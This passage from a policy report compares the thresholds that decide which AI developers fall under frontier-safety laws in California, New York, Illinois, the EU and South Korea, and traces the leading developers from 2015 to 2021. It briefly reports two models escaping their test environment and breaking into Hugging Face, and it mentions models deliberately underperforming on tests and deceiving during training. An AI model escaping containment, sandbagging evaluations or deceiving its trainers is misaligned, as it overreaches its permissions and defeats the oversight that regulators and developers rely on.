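The spending trigger could work even if the leading companies changed often, because a newcomer that spent more than $1 billion a year would come under the law without anyone adding its name to a list. But the trigger depends on a lasting link between that amount of spending and a place at the frontier. The link could break if a company built an outstanding model cheaply, and it weakens as budgets grow. A $1 billion threshold would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, when its computing bill was less than half that amount. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending far more than $1 billion in a single quarter, and a company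 well behind it could also exceed $1 billion a year. The threshold would therefore need updating, though perhaps less often than one based on compute.

### California's two conditions

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen hybrid triggers. California came first with *SB 53* (2025), which creates two tiers. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

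A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as compute the developer intends to use, so the law can apply from the start of training. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

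| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and supported languages | Also publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
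| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Employees who raise concerns | No retaliation against staff who handle safety risks | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the Act's main chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

As the last row shows, the revenue test matters more than the two tiers might suggest. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Employees of a smaller developer could still sue if it retaliated against them.

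The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, records that late amendments raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The amendments, made to meet opponents' concerns, also removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee said the bill's two tiers reflected companies' resources, with heavier duties for richer companies and basic ones for all frontier developers. The revenue test was therefore a judgement about who could afford to comply, not about whose models were more dangerous.

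The same amendments removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the final Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. According to the committee, it may recommend tests of capability in place of compute or revenue.

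Only the Legislature can act on that advice. If the department recommended a change in January 2027 and the governor signed a bill that autumn, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028.

### How far California's law reaches into the company

SB 53 imposes some company-wide duties of the kind that Ball and Ramakrishnan want. A large developer's framework must describe its internal governance and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which would make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly.

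But the framework applies only to the company's frontier models, each trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A group of small cooperating models could fall outside it, as could the weak model with dangerous knowledge of biology. The cybersecurity requirement covers the theft of unreleased model weights (the trained model's parameters) but doesn't mention training methods, so it would not cover Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a stolen algorithmic secret.

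The gap in coverage for models below the 10^26 FLOP threshold already matters, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. One training run above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but its framework and release reports need not cover its models below it.

California handles the "new model" problem by requiring a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This avoids a rigid definition but lets companies decide for themselves which modifications count.

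The law can also keep covering companies after they stop developing frontier models. It covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no date after which an old training run stops counting. A large industrial company that trained one such model and then gave up would remain a large frontier developer as long as its total revenue exceeded $500 million. It would have few models to report on but would still have to keep a framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would release the same company after one full calendar year of low spending, provided that it did not plan to return.

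### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the amended version she signed in March 2026 dropped the cost test and adopted California's definitions, which use a $500 million revenue test to separate the two tiers.

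Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers offer their models in all three states and across the country.

The New York and California laws differ more in their duties than in their triggers. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its fines, which also apply only to large developers, rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act exempts accredited colleges in New York when they do academic research, even if they train a very large model for it.

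Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the results.

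Because California, New York and Illinois use identical triggers, companies have only one definition to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan had feared that states would count compute differently, so that a model might fall under the law in one state and not in another. The shared wording reduces that risk, though officials could still interpret it differently. But any mistake in the trigger now applies in all three states, and correcting it everywhere would take three legislatures. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, and Illinois's, which start by 2029, may recommend changes to the law, but only California requires a yearly review of the definitions.

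### Triggers in federal proposals

ARI's federal blueprint keeps a compute condition but replaces the revenue test with its test of whether a firm spends $100 million a year on training. Several cheaper training runs can add up to that total, whereas SB 1047 applied the same figure to a single model. ARI would also require the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle. The regulator would eventually replace that threshold with a capability test, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

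The table compares these triggers with the state laws and with the FRONTIER Act, which uses revenue and spending together.

| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test | How the test could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, upper tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York, upper tier | Same | Same | Legislature, with an annual report from 2028 |
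| Illinois, upper tier | Same | Same | Legislature, with an annual report by 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue and spending over a rolling 36 months | Regulator could raise thresholds but not lower them |
| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Regulator reviews the compute line on a fixed cycle |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion in research spending last year, or planned for this year | Policymakers adjust as needed |

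Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has no test based on the model. The other rules apply their revenue or spending thresholds only to developers that already meet a training compute threshold, so they cannot cover a developer that has never started a training run that large, however much it earns or spends.

### What revenue and research spending each measure

A revenue threshold and a research spending threshold can give very different results for the same company. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers might spend $1.3 billion a year on research, including $400 million on training, and have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule and ARI's would both cover it. The state laws would put it in the lower tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

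A machinery manufacturer with $80 billion in sales might spend $200 million a year on AI research and train one model just above 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $120 million that year. The state laws would put the company in the upper tier because they count all of its revenue, even though almost none comes from AI. ARI's rule would cover it for that year, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's would not.

The state revenue test therefore has no effect on companies that are already large, and training compute alone decides whether the upper tier applies to them. For younger companies, the test works as a temporary exemption that ends once their revenue passes the threshold.

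A fast-growing developer can stay exempt longer than its growth would justify, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose a frontier developer starts selling in January 2028 and passes $500 million in revenue at the end of March. It remains in the lower tier until 1 January 2029, and Illinois would then give it another 90 days before the audit requirement began on 1 April. It might release several models in those 12 months. Research spending gives an earlier signal, because a developer must pay for training before it can sell the result.

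Revenue is easier to verify than research spending. Companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities, and usually nobody disputes whether a sale took place. Measuring research spending takes more judgement. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, or buy $2 billion of chips in one year and use them for five. A cloud provider that has invested in a laboratory may sell it computing at a discount. The sample text has no accounting rules for these cases. Vague rules would matter little for a company that spends $20 billion a year, but one close to the threshold could stay below it by moving costs to another category.

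Revenue has some connection to the harm a failure could cause, because a company with more sales usually has more customers who rely on it. A revenue threshold is also a reasonable way to spare young companies from expensive paperwork. It is a much weaker way to identify the leading developers, since a laboratory can reach the frontier long before its revenue crosses the threshold.

### Splitting a company to stay below the line

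A firm could try to avoid a threshold on its revenue or research spending by splitting up. A developer spending $1.8 billion on research could assign half to each of two companies, and neither would exceed a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with such schemes. Courts can "pierce the veil" and look past a sham company to its owners. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related firms, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and bank regulators test whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that a bad-faith split would be obvious.

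Some of these remedies require a lawsuit after the fact, so a clear rule in the statute is better. The sample text has no such rule, but the state laws do. They add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, so moving sales into a subsidiary would not lower the total. Affiliates include any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a common owner with it, even if that control runs through a chain of other companies.

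The affiliate rule can also bring in laboratories that have no sales. If a large company controls a start-up, the parent's revenue puts the start-up in the upper tier as soon as it meets the compute test. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. California's statute doesn't define "control", so a large minority stake with board seats could lead to a dispute. Two laboratories with equally capable models and equal budgets could face different duties because one raised its money from a single dominant backer and the other from many small ones.

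California counts affiliates together only for revenue. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use. Suppose two sister companies each perform half of a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company has used more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so neither is a frontier developer. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which would treat the sisters as one. California has no equivalent definition. A California court might still reject the arrangement, and the law's duties are probably too light to make splitting the run worthwhile. The gap would matter more if a legislature attached heavier duties to the same wording.

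### Dangerous models from small firms

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Ball and Ramakrishnan take a similar objection more seriously than the one about evasion. If models well behind the leaders could help people make biological weapons, a threshold that covered only the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers that posed this risk.

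Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for the leading firms would still be necessary, though they might not be enough. Some dangers, such as sophisticated deception during training, would probably appear first in the most advanced systems. If only a few smaller firms made dangerous models, a separate entity-based rule could cover them. If many did, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk.

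California's Legislature similarly conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Neither the Legislature nor Ball and Ramakrishnan specify what evidence should prompt it.

The objection is decisive only if the law aims to control every model above a fixed level of danger. Thresholds on revenue and spending suit a law meant to watch the companies developing the newest capabilities. A legislature mainly worried about biological weapons would need a threshold based on the model itself, whoever made it.

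## The case for thresholds on training compute

A law meant to cover dangerous models, whoever makes them, needs a test that applies to the model itself. Lawmakers have most often chosen training compute. The EU, South Korea and three US states use it today, and a US executive order used it in 2023. Heim and Koessler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for it. Toner and Fist had earlier reached a more cautious version of the same view after their workshops organised by two American think tanks.

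### A figure known before training starts

The case begins with scaling laws. When developers train models of a given design with more compute, the models make smaller errors in predicting new text, and the errors shrink at a fairly regular rate. Models with smaller errors usually do better on practical tasks too. A regulator who knows how much compute a developer plans to use can therefore guess roughly what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler admit that the guess is poor and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Abilities sometimes jump suddenly as errors shrink, and the harm a model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

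They favour it anyway, largely because test results come only after training and forecasts of those results are unreliable. A developer works out the compute in advance because it must reserve thousands of chips and budget for them. A law can therefore require it to guard the model against theft during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a related argument for compute, pointing out that tests for dangerous abilities cannot find failures nobody has thought to test for.

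Compute is also harder to manipulate than test results. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability it measures, or report only the tests that suit it. But a developer that cuts training compute without changing its methods gets a worse model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, since a capable model falls below the threshold either way.

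### From chips to FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate training compute. The simpler one multiplies the number of chips used, the number of seconds they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice (utilisation).

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, but utilisation is 35% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

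10,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 on its 34th day. It would reach only about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold common in American law, which would take the same chips 331 days.

The other method starts from the model's design. For a common type of large language model, the Commission multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in training, and then by six. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens also comes to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can therefore check one estimate against the other before training starts.

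The example run uses 21.6 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler assumed that renting an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, a rate they called optimistic. At that rate, the run would cost about $39 million before salaries and experiments. Few universities or young companies could cross the EU threshold by accident, so most need not spend anything to find out whether it applies. The threshold also covers newcomers automatically. A start-up planning this run would meet the EU's condition before it had a product, even if no official had heard of it.

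The protection for small developers weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $39 million training run would cost less than $10 million after a little over four years.

### How hard compute is to hide

Frontier training needs large clusters of advanced chips, and Toner and Fist noted that only a few companies ran the data centres that held them. Many developers rent chips from these companies, which can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without seeing its data or model design. An outsider could therefore check a developer's reported training compute without learning its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in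 regulation.

Governments have barely used this advantage. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that developers report their compute accurately or disclose every relevant run. When a developer rents chips, another company also has a record of their use, but a developer that owns its data centres holds all the records itself.

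Developers may also be tempted to count their compute in ways that keep them under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large transactions. Heavier duties make such evasion more tempting, and strict rules for large clusters might even push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder for officials to track. Toner and Fist therefore wanted to begin with light duties, mainly giving the government information about large models.

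### A first filter

Heim and Koessler think stricter duties should require better evidence. Compute is easy to measure but is weak evidence about a particular model, so crossing the threshold should trigger only notification, testing and some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft. Test results, rather than compute, would then determine whether the developer had to take further safety measures, and it could drop precautions that proved unnecessary. American environmental regulators work in a similar way when they compare the concentration of a contaminant with a set level and study the site closely only if it is higher.

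A compute threshold set above the largest existing model covers only models whose abilities nobody has seen before. One set at the level of today's leading models lets a government check what their developers say about them. A lower threshold leaves a margin for error but burdens many developers of harmless models. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the American executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the first category and the EU's 10^25 FLOP in the second.

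This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a mistake only means some paperwork and tests for the developer. It works less well against the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold doesn't get the closer examination that would reveal the danger unless the law provides another way to trigger one.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

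The EU's AI Act imposes basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider, usually the developer, must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

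Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Amendments in 2026 changed other parts of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25 FLOP.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run, so the developer in the worked example would have to give notice soon after settling its plans, possibly before training began. A developer whose estimate falls below 10^25 must keep checking its total compute.

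The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Its best argument is usually that the model is not among the most advanced, supported by test results or forecasts. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a dangerous model safe, because the law already requires safeguards. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

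The Commission does not regard "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance of rebuttal as the leading models improve. This corrects some of the threshold's over-inclusion without changing the number, though each developer has to seek rebuttal itself.

The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Annex XIII lists the criteria and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A designated provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

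ESM3 is a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it because of other properties, including the kinds of data it takes in and produces. ESM3 is a useful example of a model that a general compute threshold misses. But designation would depend on officials accepting that a specialised model is general-purpose, which a developer could dispute.

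### Changing the threshold and modifying a model

The Commission can change the threshold or add others by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. California's officials can only advise their legislature to amend SB 53.

The law requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that these can justify opposite changes to the threshold. If better methods let developers build the same model with half the compute, the threshold must fall to keep covering it. Cheaper chips let more people afford a model trained with 10^25 FLOP but don't make it any more dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold and spare small developers. An alternative is a frontier-connected threshold, for example one tenth of the compute used in the largest training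 run so far, which moves without a decision by officials. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators correct it.

Companies often adapt models that others have built. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, that is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company without this information can therefore become responsible after using less compute, which gives it a reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

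When the original developer updates a model, the Commission treats it as the same model. Testing and risk assessment must continue for as long as the model exists, so this avoids much of the argument over when a model counts as new.

### Enforcement without a visible list

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a withdrawal from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

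The EU's AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The office still depends heavily on what developers disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

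*Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official list had come to light by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty began. Without one, outsiders cannot easily challenge an omission, and the EU's rule lacks the certainty of a named list.

### Three American thresholds that did not last

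President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including how they protected the models and what their safety tests found. A threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, although it is below the EU's general one.

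The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal connections that were capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, or in about 33 days at 35% utilisation. The government could therefore learn who was able to cross the training threshold before anyone did.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because the order was not a statute, a president could change or revoke it quickly.

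California's SB 1047 would have put the 10^26 FLOP threshold into law, combined with a $100 million cost test. The final version also covered anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The cost condition made coverage depend on efficiency as well as scale. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, so the bill would not have covered a model just above the compute threshold. At the 35% utilisation of the worked example, the same compute would cost about $143 million and the bill would have covered the model. The effective compute threshold would also have risen each year, because a fixed sum buys more FLOP as chips get cheaper. That would have exempted small developers, but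 also increasingly capable models.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Besides his worry about small specialised models, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He was objecting partly to compute as a measure and partly to the duties. The following year he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties.

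The Commerce Department used the same threshold for export control in the AI Diffusion Framework, which it issued in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week. The framework was mainly meant to limit sales of advanced chips abroad, but it also required a licence to send model weights to most countries if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. It exempted weights that anyone could already download, and closed models weaker than the best open model. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open models improved, with no change to the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

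A new president discarded two of the three measures and a governor vetoed the third. None failed because officials had found compute impossible to measure, so their history offers little evidence about how well a compute threshold would work over several years.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the government. A decree sets the threshold, so the government can change it without amending the Act.

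A system qualifies under the decree only if it meets the compute threshold, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a serious, widespread risk to life, safety or basic rights. The last two conditions can exempt a harmless system above the threshold, much as rebuttal does in the EU, but South Korea has no equivalent of Annex XIII for bringing in a dangerous system below it.

### What to count as training

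A threshold is only as clear as the rule for adding up the FLOP. The European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, with several exceptions:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
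| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Failed experiments that only teach researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model to serve as a teacher | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could exploit this by publishing its data before training on it, but that would also give the data to its competitors.

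Compute from a failed run counts only if the final model builds on that run. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then completes another with 8 × 10^24. If the new run starts from scratch, the total is 8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. If it starts from the abandoned model's weights, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the law applies. This rule is reasonable, though a regulator would need the developer's internal records to know which had happened.

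There is more disagreement about whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training. In this stage, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler left this compute out because it was a small share of the total, because the scaling laws they relied on describe pre-training, and because customers fine-tune models so often that constant recounting would be a burden. They accepted estimates that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for them. But as the share of compute spent after pre-training grows, leaving it out ignores a large and deliberate part of training.

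The Commission's general rule covers the compute that updates the model during reinforcement learning. It probably also covers the compute that generates the model's attempts, which resemble private synthetic data, but the guidelines do not mention them specifically. California's SB 53 avoids some of this doubt by naming reinforcement learning.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", leaves a wider gap. A developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and use it to build a strong student with 5 × 10^24. The student would fall below the EU threshold because the teacher's training compute does not count, although the compute used to generate non-public training data for the student does. The law covers the teacher separately if it is on the EU market, and the Commission could designate the student, but neither safeguard applies to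 the student automatically. Counting the teacher's compute would be difficult when the teacher belongs to a rival, since the student's developer may not know the figure.

Estimates near the threshold are also imprecise. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25. It also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second at half the precision, so two developers with the same chips and schedule can report very different totals. These details hardly matter for a model far above the threshold.

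None of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) counts inference, the compute a model uses to answer questions. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem, without increasing the model's training compute.

Under continual learning, a model keeps training after release, so its training compute has no final total. EU legislators referred to compute used before deployment, but the Commission expects providers to monitor the total throughout a model's life. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 every month. The model passes the 10^25 threshold in the seventh month, but if the developer planned the updates from the start, it should notify the Commission then. Because the total never falls, a model that keeps training will eventually cross the threshold even if it is slipping behind its rivals. In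 the EU, the provider could then try to rebut the presumption, but SB 53 offers no such procedure.

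## Who led AI development from 2015 to 2021

Each kind of trigger fails if the set of leading developers changes faster than officials can revise the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect slow change but don't count the changes, and 2015 to 2021 is a good period to start counting. During those years, universities dropped out of the largest projects, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers in 2026, were founded.

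### Two ways to find the leaders

One way to identify the leading developers is to find who ran the largest known training runs each year. The fullest record is Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which covers more than 3,000 models and estimates their training compute where developers have published enough information. The other way is to list the results that researchers treated as landmarks, regardless of how much compute they used.

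Companies publish selectively, and any list of landmarks depends on judgement and hindsight. Counts from Epoch AI's database also change as its staff add old models. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gave both two and eleven as the number of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* later gave five. These sources are more reliable for identifying the leaders than for counting models.

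| Year | Largest known training runs | Landmark results |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DeepMind's AlphaGo (board game) | Microsoft's ResNet (images) |
| 2016 | Google's translation system | AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Google's Transformer (language) |
| 2018 | An image-recognition network, probably Facebook's | Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT (language) |
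| 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five (video games) | OpenAI's GPT-2 (language) |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 (language) | GPT-3 and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) |
| 2021 | Language models from Google, Baidu, and Microsoft with Nvidia | OpenAI's Codex (programming) and DeepMind's Gopher (language) |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. If the two count as one company, at least one company appears in both methods' columns in every year except 2015 and 2018.

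### 2015: photographs and a broken rule

In 2015 the best-known measure of progress was ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Programs were usually scored on how often the right answer was missing from their five best guesses. A University of Toronto team cut this error rate to 16.4% in 2012, and Google won with 6.7% in 2014. In 2015 Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing reached 3.57% with a network 152 layers deep. Its team took first place in all five main tracks across ImageNet and a sister contest, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported in *Deep Residual Learning*.

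Baidu, the Chinese search company, had claimed the best score earlier that year. In June the organisers announced that a Baidu team had used extra accounts to test its programs at least 200 times in six months, although the rules allowed two tests a week. Repeated testing let the team tune its program to the test photographs. The organisers asked the team not to take part for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

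Baidu remained a significant developer after the scandal. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used for well-known results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Baidu's speech-recognition system of December 2015 took 0.25 to 0.30 petaflop/s-days (about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP), and Microsoft's winning network took 0.117 (about 1.0 × 10^19). Facebook also had a strong laboratory, led since 2013 by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image recognition.

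In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion in a private match at Go, a board game that computers had long failed to master. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates a new class of unusually large training runs from AlphaGo. DeepMind did not announce the win until January 2016, so an official listing firms to regulate in December 2015 could not have known about the year's most important training run.

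University groups were still among the leaders. Researchers at Montreal had recently introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and an early form of the "attention" mechanism that language models now rely on. OpenAI estimates that each took less than 0.02 petaflop/s-days of computation to train. OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google.

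### 2016 to 2018: games at the top, language underneath

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Its successors AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, were the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues estimate that these two models used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model.

Google meanwhile worked on language. Its 2016 translation system took about 79 petaflop/s-days to train by OpenAI's estimate, or 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP. In June 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a network design that relates all the words in a passage to each other at once instead of processing them in order, which let training spread across many more chips. Nearly every leading language model since has used the design or a variant. Yet the version in the original paper took only 0.089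 petaflop/s-days, about one nine-hundredth of the translation system's total, so a ranking by compute would have missed it.

Two language models followed in 2018. OpenAI's GPT learned by predicting the next word of a text, and Google's BERT learned by filling in missing words. Neither used nearly as much compute as the largest training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) leaves out the AlphaGo family as exceptional. It finds that a single image-recognition network, which it treats as an outlier, took about 78% of the training compute tracked that year. This was probably a network that Facebook trained on Instagram photographs, which shows how easily one unusual experiment can put a company at the top of a compute ranking for a year.

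Much of this movement would not have affected a law that lists companies. The centre of progress passed from DeepMind's game-playing group to Google's language researchers, but both had the same owner, so a law that named Google in 2015 would not have needed amending.

### 2019 to 2021: a race in language models

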